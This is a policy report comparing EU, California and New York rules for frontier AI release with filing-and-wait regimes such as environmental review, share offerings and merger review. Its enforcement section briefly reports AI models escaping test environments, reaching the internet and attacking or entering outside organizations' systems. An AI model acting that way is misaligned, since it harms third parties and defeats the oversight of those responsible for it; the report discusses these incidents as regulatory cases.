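Companies must send the report "by the time they place a model on the market", so they can send it on the day of release. The code of practice (Samwald et al.) also allows a delay of up to 15 business days "to facilitate the placing on the market of a model". A company that uses this delay must promptly send an interim report containing its reasons for accepting the risks and any information about the model that changes the wider risk landscape. The full test results and samples can follow while the public is already using the model.

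The delay has one condition that depends on the regulator, which is that the AI Office "considers the Signatory to be acting in good faith". If the AI Office refused, the company would lose the extra three weeks for its paperwork, but it could still finish the report, send it and release the model the same day. No measure in the chapter requires the AI Office to reply to a report, approve it or read it before release. The Model Report is therefore an information-forcing duty under the one-question test.

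### What the Commission can do with the information

The Commission's enforcement powers come from the Act, so they apply whether or not a company has signed the code. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, allows the Commission to request a company's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The request must set a deadline and mention the fines for wrong or incomplete answers.

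If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can test the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows an evaluation after the AI Office consults the Board, which represents the EU's member states. The AI Office may evaluate a model to check compliance or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a formal alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that advises it. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work and can request access to the model and its source code. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the detailed rules for these evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to a fine. The rules took effect on August 10, 2026.

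*Article 93* of the AI Act gives the European Commission its most important power over the release of models. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that a company comply with certain duties, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". A request to reduce a risk must follow an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. The clause on restriction and recall does not repeat that condition, so the Commission could perhaps act on a company's own report or on an incident without evaluating the model first, though it would need good evidence to persuade a court that a recall was necessary.

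Under Article 101 of the Act, the European Commission can fine a company that ignores such a request up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to infringing the Act, giving misleading information or refusing access to a model. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum is €900 million, compared with at most $1 million per violation in California.

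Even so, the Commission cannot switch off a model. It depends on the company to obey, and a company might accept a 3% fine to keep a sufficiently profitable model available. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments when it explains how to set the amount of a penalty, but the power it grants is to impose fines. It is therefore unclear whether the Commission could penalize a company for each additional day it kept a model available.

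Companies also have procedural rights. The Commission must send a company its preliminary findings and hear the company's response before imposing a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. For a restriction or recall, a recital in the Act, reproduced by Springlex (2024), adds, where companies need them, the rights in the EU's general law on product safety checks. That law normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, except in urgent cases.

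The Digital Omnibus on AI, a recent package of amendments, did not change these powers. The Commission's edition of the Act, which incorporates amendments up to July 27, 2026, shows no changes to Articles 91, 92, 93 or 101. The package did postpone the rules for certain high-risk AI systems, which will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

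### How a Model Report could lead to a recall

In a hypothetical case, a company releases a model with an interim report, and people use the model throughout the review that follows. The AI Office receives the full report three weeks later. Its staff notice that the company tested the model's biology skills only with safeguards switched on, and they ask for the missing results. The company replies evasively, so the AI Office consults the Board, gets access to the model and finds that a simple trick defeats the safeguards. The Commission then proposes a restriction, hears the company's objections and requests the restriction.

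Article 93 is a power to stop a model rather than a form of prior approval, because the Commission has to show why the model should be stopped. Under an approval rule, the company would have to show why it should be allowed.

The Model Report makes it easier for the Commission to build a case, because each company must list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for treating the risk as acceptable would no longer hold. If a company wrote that its model was safe as long as nobody could remove the safeguards cheaply, and a researcher then removed them for $200, the Commission could cite that statement. The company would have to update its report and would have trouble arguing that the risk was still acceptable.

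Before the Commission issues an order, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter without an order. The Commission calls its less formal compliance talks with companies its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for when talks are not enough. A company that expects to deal with the AI Office for years may well show it a draft report before release and delay the launch if officials are worried. If so, the EU already has some influence over release dates, but that influence depends on the company's willingness to listen, and outsiders cannot easily tell how often officials use it.

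It is less clear whether the Commission could use Article 93 before a release. The Commission has known about the model since the company notified it, and Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's "development". In September 2026 the Commission told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that companies' duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that this was much less certain. The Act is a product law built around placing things on the market, and Gori saw no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing.

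The Act's definition of a general-purpose model supports Gori's doubts, because it leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The word "development" in Article 55 could mean that duties begin during development, or only that a company with a model on the market must also deal with risks that arose while the model was being built. Either way, withdrawal and recall make sense only for a model that people can already use.

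### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission started with a small team. Earlier in 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Another 38 people were joining to monitor AI companies when enforcement began, according to McNeil's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). The Commission also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

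Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Companies whose models pose systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. Soares reports that the office asked companies how they secure their models, whether they allow independent testing, and how they monitor models after release.

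After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, Anthropic found that a Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organizations. In September, Google reported that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test. According to Soares, the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to report a May incident in which its models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service. The duty to report such incidents already applied in May, although the Commission could not yet enforce it.

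On September 11 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that market restriction was one of the Act's strongest tools but had an obvious weakness, because a company can say that it has fixed the problem, or that it has shut the model down and now uses another.

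The Scientific Panel held a special meeting about the incidents on October 9. A few days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Lawyers objected that the Act's research exemption covers such testing.

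In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin that month or be delayed until January. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

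As of December 6, 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined a company or restricted a model under these rules. Nearly five months after OpenAI's disclosure, it was still gathering facts. It might well move faster against a model that was harming the public, since the summer's incidents happened in tests and the Commission's authority over tests is in doubt. But no one yet knows how long the Commission would take to recall a model after receiving a worrying Model Report.

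## Why lawmakers chose disclosure and left approval out

California and New York passed bills that would have made it illegal to release a model posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Neither bill required a company to get the state's permission first. California's governor vetoed the first bill in 2024. New York's governor signed the second only after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and the amendment removed the ban. Public documents link the shift toward disclosure to doubts about the science, industry opposition and, in New York, a decision to copy California. They contain little direct evidence of why neither bill included an approval system.

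### The ban in California's SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training one, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The developer could not release the model if there was an "unreasonable risk" of such a harm.

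The ban also covered using a model inside the company for anything beyond training or evaluating it. If a company's programmers used an unreleased model to write code for its successor, the company would have had to meet the same standard as for a public release. The current state laws only require the company to submit periodic summaries of the risks.

Under this prohibition, the developer itself decided whether the risk was unreasonable, and it had up to 30 days after the model went into use to submit its first statement of compliance to the attorney general. The bill created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve regulations, such as changes to the definition of a covered model, but not to approve model releases. An earlier version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, also let the developer decide whether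 it could make a "positive safety determination".

The attorney general could sue for damages. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could also seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the penalty for a first violation could reach $10 million. The attorney general could also seek an injunction, which might have stopped a release if the office learned of the danger in time.

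Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and was not based on evidence about where the technology was heading. He agreed that companies must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face severe consequences. He did not mention the ban on release in the message.

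A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold and puts most of its duties only on companies with revenue above $500 million. SB 53 therefore focuses even more on the biggest developers than the bill he had vetoed, so his objection about size can hardly have been decisive. The two bills differ more in how much they require. The burden of SB 1047's duties probably mattered more than the veto message suggests, though this is an inference.

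### The RAISE Act before and after its amendment

New York's legislature passed its own ban on June 12, 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) prohibited large developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. As in SB 1047, the ban also covered the company's own use of the model, except to develop or evaluate it. The attorney general could seek an injunction and penalties, but no official had to review a model before the developer released or used it.

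Readers disagreed about what kind of law the RAISE Act was. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a commentary on the text, called it "centrally a transparency bill". The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) listed the New York ban under the heading "Strict Liability". That label is misleading because strict liability usually makes a company pay for harm however careful it was, while the ban applied only to unreasonable risks.

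Lawmakers had already weakened the bill before they passed it. PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953* reports that a new version replaced the June 3 text on June 9. The older text, from the New York State Senate, contained an annual independent audit and a section protecting whistleblowers. The text that passed has neither, though it kept the release ban. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists the audit and the whistleblower section among the provisions the 2026 amendment removed, but they were already gone when the legislature voted.

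The ban did not survive negotiation with Governor Kathy Hochul. She signed the act on December 19, 2025, with a memo that raised concerns. Cooley reports that the memo made her signature conditional on an agreement to amend the act. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* then repealed the whole article and replaced it with one that closely follows California's law. The new article also drops the duty to prevent unreasonable risk. In place of that duty, it has a statement of legislative intent that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

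The original act was due to take effect on March 19, 2026, 90 days after it became law, and Hochul signed the amendment on March 27. New York therefore appears to have had a ban on unreasonably risky releases for about a week.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE, June 2025 | RAISE, amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releases with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| State approval before release | No | No | No | No |
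| Internal use | Covered by the ban, except training and evaluation | Risk summaries to the state | Covered by the ban, except development and evaluation | Risk summaries to the state |
| Injunction against a release written into the act | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Independent audit | Every year | None | None | None |
| Maximum penalty for a developer | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

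The bans would have mattered most for a company with a weak safety framework. Suppose a company sets its danger threshold for biology very high and releases a model that falls below it but can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. Under SB 53, the company has complied with its framework. Under the June 2025 RAISE Act, the attorney general could have argued that the release was illegal even though the framework permitted it.

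### The reasons on record

The clearest reason officials and their advisers gave was that nobody knew enough to write a good standard. After the veto, Newsom asked academics and policy experts Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes to lead a study of how California should govern frontier AI. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), pointed to "the lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation" and recommended policies that generate evidence to inform later ones. Under its "trust but verify" approach, companies would publish information about their systems, and others would have ways to check it.

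The report took no position on any bill, so it did not reject the release ban. Bommasani and colleagues warned that some harms could be irreversible, and they did not want lawmakers to wait for a disaster. They counted simulations, adversarial testing and the history of other industries as evidence.

Ignorance about how to test models is a serious objection to a licence that depends on specified tests. If the tests are poor, the regulator will delay harmless models and approve dangerous ones, and its approval may reassure people who ought to be worried. The objection has less force against the bans that California and New York considered, because they relied on "unreasonable risk", a general legal standard of the kind courts apply in negligence cases. Lawmakers can enact that standard without first settling on a test for biological weapons. The drawback is that a company has to guess how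 a judge would view its decision if something went wrong.

Not knowing enough about AI's risks can even be an argument for requiring approval. Carpenter and Ezell's account of drug regulation suggests that approval requirements produce evidence, because companies run expensive experiments when they cannot sell a drug without them. A disclosure law that lets each company choose its own tests produces only the evidence the company was willing to pay for.

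California's final law also generates less evidence than the state's experts wanted. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the July draft, quoted the experts' view that transparency "is not sufficient" alone, because developers do not fully understand the risks of their own models. The committee therefore added independent audits but delayed them until 2030 to give what it called a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. The drafters also anticipated that a company might release a model that posed a catastrophic risk, and the July draft required the company to publish its reasons for going ahead rather than forbidding the release.

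By September most of this was gone. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), its analysis of the amended bill, lists changes that lawmakers had made "to address opposition concerns":

- They dropped the audits.
- They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
- They took away the attorney general's power to update which companies the law covers.
- They made companies' assessments of risk from internal use confidential.
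- They narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

The last change fits badly with the aim of gathering evidence, because catastrophes are rare and most of what a regulator could learn about them in advance comes from near misses. For example, if a thief copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the state may never find out.

This list is the best evidence that industry pressure shaped the California law. There is less evidence that such pressure led to the veto of SB 1047. Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, describes "an intense lobbying campaign by the tech industry" to defeat the bill, but that does not prove the campaign caused the veto. Opposition to SB 53 cannot explain why that law has no release ban, because the July draft already lacked one. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, had left it out,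 quite possibly because he expected another veto.

Industry had mixed reactions to SB 53's disclosure duties. In a joint letter reproduced by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, three trade associations called the $1 million fine excessive for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for 60 days to correct violations. They also thought quarterly reports on internal use were unnecessary and that companies should not have to justify what they redact. Anthropic supported the bill, praising it for using disclosure instead of "the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". It noted that it and other leading companies already followed most of the practices, and argued that a legal duty would stop competitors from gaining an advantage by disclosing less. Anthropic has since called for rules that go beyond transparency.

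Newsom also considered speed and competition. He pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and warned against "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". An approval system does delay releases. If a model is a company's best for six months, a 60-day review uses up a third of that time. A company could not avoid the rule by moving its headquarters if the rule applied wherever the model was sold, but users could still download foreign models whose weights are public. A self-judged ban imposes no fixed delay, so speed is a good reason to avoid licensing but a fairly weak reason to delete the bans.

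In New York, the documented cause is the condition Hochul set. The amendment takes its definitions and framework requirements almost word for word from California's law, which suggests that Hochul and the legislature wanted companies to face one set of rules. That aim is reasonable, since conflicting standards would add cost without necessarily adding safety. But it made a provision's absence from California's law a reason to remove it from New York's, whatever its merits.

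### Explanations with less evidence

Any approval system needs an agency that can understand the models, and neither California nor New York had one. California sends its reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which mainly handles disasters. The lack of a suitable agency could plausibly explain why lawmakers avoided approval, but neither the veto message nor the committee's account of the later cuts gives it as a reason. States can also create agencies, as New York did with its new AI office, so the capacity problem may be a reason to start small and build up. *Certified Safe* (2024), which argues for approval regulation of frontier AI, recommends that governments put several other measures in place first.

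Both states faced the threat of federal preemption, meaning a federal law that would override state laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation. On December 11, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Cooley notes that by March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to preempt them. A governor might well have concluded that a mild law matching California's would be easier to defend. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but the White House wanted to override disclosure laws too, so a milder law offered limited protection.

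The EU left approval out for different reasons. Its voluntary code of practice could not have created a licence, because the code can explain how to meet the AI Act's duties but cannot give the Commission a power that the Act does not. The choice therefore lay with the EU's legislators, who could have required approval in the Act itself. European product law, to which the Act belongs, already requires certification by an outside body for many medical devices, and the Act requires it for some biometric systems. Legislators did not require anything similar for general-purpose models. One likely reason is that a certifier needs definite tests to apply, and few have been agreed.

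The US Constitution limits both kinds of rule. A disclosure law can violate the First Amendment if it forces a company to express opinions on a controversial subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably done this by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. In December 2025 the AI company xAI sued California over a law requiring summaries of training data, arguing among other things that the law compelled speech. SB 53 could face a similar challenge, though a test result is more like a fact than an opinion.

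An approval law raises the problem of prior restraint, a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking, which courts view with great suspicion. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals panel held that the government could not require a licence to publish encryption source code abroad, although the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. A state that licensed frontier models would have to argue that it was regulating a dangerous product rather than speech. That argument seems strong for a system that can carry out cyberattacks on its own, but weaker for one that only answers questions. Constitutional risk probably made disclosure look safer, but Newsom did not give it as a reason.

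### The argument over licensing

The scholarly case for licensing starts from the difficulty of correcting mistakes after a model is released. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) identifies three problems with frontier models: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, misuse is hard to prevent once a model is in use, and a model's abilities can spread quickly through theft, copying or open release. All three make it better to find dangers before release, particularly when a company plans to publish a model's weights, because it could not get the copies back.

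The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" proposed a regulatory system with three parts. These were a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what companies are doing, and a way to enforce the standards, with licensing as one option. The state laws have so far mainly established registration and reporting. On this view, disclosure is necessary but not sufficient, because a regulator that knows about a dangerous model still needs a standard to judge it by and the power to act.

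Carpenter and Ezell know approval regulation well, but they doubted that it could be applied simply to frontier AI. Their first concern is that a drug is a fixed molecule with a stated use, whereas a company can change a model every week, connect it to new tools or remove its safeguards. The possible harms are also too poorly understood for a regulator to assign them sensible probabilities. A dangerous model can spread from one user to many others, and responsibility is divided among the company that trains the model, those that adapt it and those that build products with it. Although a drug trial can measure a drug's effects on the patients who take it, no trial of similar size can show what a million people will do with a model.

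Some of these difficulties also apply to disclosure. SB 53 has to define a frontier model and specify when a modified version is different enough to need a new report. Drawing that line slightly wrong does little harm, because the result is an unnecessary document or a missing one. Under a licensing system, the same error could keep a harmless update off the market or let a dangerous one through with the state's approval. Carpenter and Ezell thought that better testing methods and experience with other kinds of regulation could make approval more workable. That conclusion supports disclosure as a first stage, provided that somebody uses what is learned from it.

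In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that the law should focus on the large companies developing frontier AI rather than on individual models. A computing threshold goes out of date as developers find ways to reach the same ability with less computing power. Many of the risks also depend on how a company behaves, including how well it protects its weights, what it lets unreleased models do, and whether its safety staff can object. Requiring approval before release does nothing about a model that the company never releases.

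This is a good objection to making public release the only checkpoint, but it isn't decisive against approval itself, because a government can license companies as well as products. Banks, for example, need a charter to operate, and their supervisors can restrict what they do afterwards. Experts also disagreed about what should trigger the requirements. Bommasani and colleagues cautioned against thresholds based on a company's general features, since a small firm can build a dangerous model. All three states still adopted a revenue threshold.

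### The 2026 defence of transparency first

The fullest defence of California's approach is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in November 2026, after a year of SB 53. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues start from what they call an evidence dilemma, in which acting too early may lock in rules that do not work, while waiting may leave society exposed. They argue that a disclosure law reduces the dilemma by producing evidence for the next decision. They trust companies to design their own safety practices because the companies hold most of the expertise, and they want public bodies to check the results.

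Singer, Ziosi and colleagues include several people who worked on the 2025 California report, so their paper is more a restatement by the approach's designers, one year on, than an independent verdict. They disclose that one co-author, Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic and that Ball, an adviser, has joined OpenAI. They do not claim that disclosure is enough, and they write that SB 53 should not be "the final chapter". They accept that the risks have changed, because models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases. They also expect many governments to want confidence in a model's safety testing before allowing its deployment, which is close to the reasoning behind an approval requirement.

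The case for waiting has weakened since Newsom's veto in 2024, when he could fairly say that the evidence was thin. By late 2026 the companies' own reports described models capable of serious cyberattacks. The argument for waiting now depends more on the shortage of good tests and capable regulators than on doubt that the danger exists. Disclosure can help with the tests, but regulators would still need training and funding.

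Under SB 53, companies will keep the same freedom to release their models, however alarming the reported incidents are, until the legislature passes another bill and a governor signs it. The law requires the Office of Emergency Services to send the legislature an anonymized summary of those incidents every year, and the Department of Technology to recommend changes to the law's definitions. Both duties begin on January 1, 2027, more than two years after the veto.

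## Filing rules elsewhere that do hold things back

Companies in other fields also have to give the government information, and some must wait a month, a year or longer before they can proceed. In each case, the wait comes from an additional rule that forbids the company to build, sell, merge or start a trial until a set period has passed or an official has acted.

The six regimes below differ most in what happens when the regulator does nothing. With US share offerings, mergers and drug trials, the company may go ahead when the period ends. With US environmental reviews, new chemicals since 2016 and generative AI services in China, it may not go ahead until the regulator acts.

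| Regime | Filing | Basic wait | Who can extend it | If the regulator stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US environmental review | Permit application, then an environmental impact statement | Up to 2 years for the statement | The agency, after consulting the applicant | The project keeps waiting |
| US share offerings | Registration statement | 20 days | The company, which usually waives the limit | Sales may begin, unless the company has waived the limit |
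| US mergers | Notification form and documents | 30 days, or 15 for cash tender offers | The agencies, by asking for more information | The merger may close |
| US drug trials | Investigational new drug application | 30 days | The FDA, by ordering a hold | The trial may begin |
| New chemicals in the US | Premanufacture notice | 90 days | The regulator, by up to 90 more days, or longer if the company agrees | Production could begin before 2016, but now it cannot |
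| Generative AI services in China | Security assessment and supporting documents | No published limit | The regulator | The service stays closed to the public |

### Environmental impact statements

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions, including decisions to give permits to private companies. If the effects may be significant, the agency has to produce an environmental impact statement that describes them and compares the alternatives. The act requires only this analysis, and the agency does not have to choose the least harmful option, as the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025) explains.

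Projects still wait, because the agency cannot lawfully issue a federal permit until it has finished the statement, and a company that needs the permit cannot build without it. The company can supply data and even draft the statement, but the agency decides when it is finished. A project that needs no federal permit, money or land usually falls outside the act and does not have to wait.

The Supreme Court set out the limits of the duty in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989; reproduced on FindLaw). In 1978 a company applied to build a ski resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in a national forest in Washington State. The Forest Service circulated a draft statement in 1982 but held back the final version while Congress considered protecting the mountain as wilderness. In 1984 it published the final version and decided to allow a resort with 16 lifts. The state's game department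 warned that the area's mule deer herd could shrink by more than half, while the Forest Service estimated 15%.

Four environmental and sporting groups sued, and an appeals court agreed that the Forest Service needed a complete plan for reducing the damage before issuing the permit. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that the Forest Service could have approved the resort even if the entire herd would be lost, as long as it had properly studied the loss first. The Court wrote that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed - rather than unwise - agency action".

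The resort's supporters therefore won, but eleven years had passed since the company applied. The lawsuit took up much of that time, and Congress took up some of it. The company still could not start building until the Forest Service approved its detailed construction plan.

In 2023, Congress gave agencies two years to complete an impact statement and one year to complete an environmental assessment, the shorter study they use when significant effects are unlikely or unknown. An agency that cannot finish in time may extend the deadline, in consultation with the applicant, by "only so much additional time as is necessary", according to the statute on GovInfo. The applicant can ask a court to review a missed deadline and order a new schedule, but the court does not grant the permit.

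One mining company found this remedy slow. Signal Peak Energy asked a court in February 2024 to enforce the two-year limit for its coal mine expansion in Montana. According to the Congressional Research Service, the court ruled six months later that the request was premature because the government might still meet the deadline or extend it. The agency issued the statement in June 2025.

Official data on these delays come from the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). The median statement completed in 2024 took 2.2 years, down from 3.6 years in 2019, and 41% of the 2024 statements took two years or less. Of the 1,903 statements finished between 2010 and 2024, 15 took 13 to 14 years. After finishing a statement, agencies typically took nearly three more months to make a decision, although the rules at the time required a gap of only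 30 days.

These figures include pauses, some caused by the applicant or Congress, so they overstate how long the writing took. They also describe a small minority of federal decisions. About 95% of the actions that NEPA covers fall into categories that agencies have already found harmless, and 1% or fewer need a full impact statement.

### How courts turn a flawed document into a delay

Court review makes it risky for an agency to save time by writing a careless statement. Opponents of a project can sue after the agency approves it, and a judge who finds the statement inadequate usually cancels the approval and sends the matter back to the agency. Judges sometimes leave the approval in place while the agency fixes the statement, and less often they order the work to stop.

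Fewer than 1% of decisions under NEPA end up in court, but large projects are much more likely to. *Environmental Litigation on Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* examined 355 of the largest US projects that completed a federal environmental study between 2010 and 2018. Opponents filed lawsuits against 28% of those that needed a full impact statement, and against nearly two-thirds of the solar projects.

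The Breakthrough Institute's *The Procedural Hangover* covers more than 1,400 court cases. The median project in its data spent a year and seven months in litigation, and 7% spent more than six years. Courts found a legal flaw and made the agency revise or redo its analysis in only 26% of the rulings. So most of the projects delayed by litigation already had a lawful statement.

In one of the institute's cases, the Forest Service planned to thin trees and burn undergrowth on about 7,000 acres of a California forest to reduce wildfire risk. A conservation group sued in 2013 over the threatened northern spotted owl. In 2017 a judge found the agency's environmental study inadequate and halted the project until the agency supplied more analysis. The Forest Service won the final appeal in 2019, but a huge fire burned the whole site the following year, before the work had properly begun. The institute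 campaigns against this kind of litigation but concedes that nobody can know how much the thinning would have helped.

Environmental review may delay projects less than these figures suggest. The Center for Progressive Reform argues that it is rarely the main cause of delay over a project's whole life. That is plausible, because a project may also be waiting for money, land or a state permit while the agency prepares its review. The data measure how long reviews and lawsuits last, but not how much sooner projects would have been built without them.

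In 2025 the Supreme Court made it much harder to stop a project over a flawed environmental impact statement. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned a railway of about 88 miles that would carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah. The Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railways, completed its statement in August 2021 and approved the line a few months later. An appeals court cancelled parts of the approval in August 2023 because it found that the board had not properly examined the extra drilling and refining the line would encourage.

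The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0 on May 29, 2025. Kranz and Perls (2025), in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, explain that agencies no longer have to study the effects of separate projects they do not regulate, and that judges must defer to an agency's choices about how much to study. The Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025) likewise concludes that the scope of a review is now largely up to the agency.

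The Court also changed the remedy. Before 2025, a company could lose its permit because the agency had left something out of the statement. Such an omission may no longer justify cancelling an approval unless there is reason to think the agency might have rejected the project after filling the gap.

Appeals courts have moved away from close review of agencies' work under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). Bloomberg Government's *Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews* quotes a ruling that "the era of searching NEPA Review is over—or at least it should be". Environmental groups have still won some cases in the lower courts, including challenges to logging that the Forest Service approved without identifying where it would take place.

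The executive branch has also been shortening reviews. In 2025 the White House's environmental council withdrew its government-wide rules, including the 30-day wait before a decision. The Interior Department created an optional procedure that aims to finish impact statements for certain energy projects in 28 days. Kranz and Perls warn that very short reviews may backfire by provoking more lawsuits. In June 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed firm page limits and deadlines for its own reviews, according to the National Law Review.

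Congress may go further. *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill* (Geman, 2026) reports that the Senate passed a bipartisan permitting bill on November 19, 2026. The bill was in the House two days later, according to *The Permitting Bill (BAAJA)*, a tracker run by the campaign group More Than Just Parks. For now, an agency still has to complete a required statement before it issues the permit, but it can write a shorter one with less fear of losing in court.

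### Selling shares to the public

US securities law is the closest in spirit to the AI transparency laws. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company that wants to sell shares to the public files a registration statement describing its business, finances, managers and risks. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does not decide whether the shares are a good investment, so a company with very poor prospects may sell its shares if it describes those prospects accurately. Similarly, a developer may release a model under California's SB 53 after reporting alarming test results.

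But the company may not sell any shares until its registration statement becomes "effective". By default, this happens automatically 20 days after filing. An amendment normally restarts the count.

Very few companies making their first offering rely on the 20 days. The rest include a standard sentence, called a delaying amendment, that stops the registration statement from taking effect until the SEC acts or the company removes the sentence. SEC staff usually send their first comments after about a month, and several rounds of questions and revisions may follow, so the process commonly takes a few months. Large, established companies can avoid the wait because certain registration statements they file take effect immediately.

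A company has two reasons to give up its legal right to proceed. First, it usually sets its share price just before the sale, but the law normally requires a statement that takes effect automatically to include the price. Second, if a statement contains a material falsehood or omits an important fact, the SEC can issue a stop order after notice and a hearing, which suspends the statement and halts sales under it. Investors can also sue over these errors. A company that ignores the staff's questions risks both a stop order and lawsuits, and its bankers would probably refuse to proceed.

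During the federal government shutdown in the autumn of 2025, most of the SEC's staff were on leave, so nobody could complete the usual reviews. The agency announced that companies could remove the delaying sentence and leave out the price, then let their statements take effect after 20 days. Navan, a business travel company, went public this way in October. The legal default had always been that a statement takes effect unless the SEC acts, but companies had rarely had a reason to use it.

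### Merging two large companies

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to report large mergers to the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department before completing them. The companies file a form describing the deal, along with internal documents about its likely effects on competition. They must then wait 30 days, or 15 if one company is buying the other's shares through a cash tender offer. If the agencies do nothing in that time, the companies may merge. Companies that close early can be fined more than $50,000 a day.

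During the first period, either agency can ask for more information, which is called a second request. The merger then has to wait until 30 days after both companies have substantially complied (10 days for a cash tender offer). Complying often takes months, because a second request can cover millions of documents. The companies control part of this delay through how quickly they hand over the material. They also frequently agree to give the agency extra time, since they would rather negotiate than face a lawsuit.

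In the 2022 fiscal year, companies reported 3,152 transactions, and the agencies issued second requests for 47 of them, less than 2%. Most companies therefore waited a month or less. The few deals that received a serious investigation have taken about a year on average from announcement to outcome, according to regular counts by the law firm Dechert.

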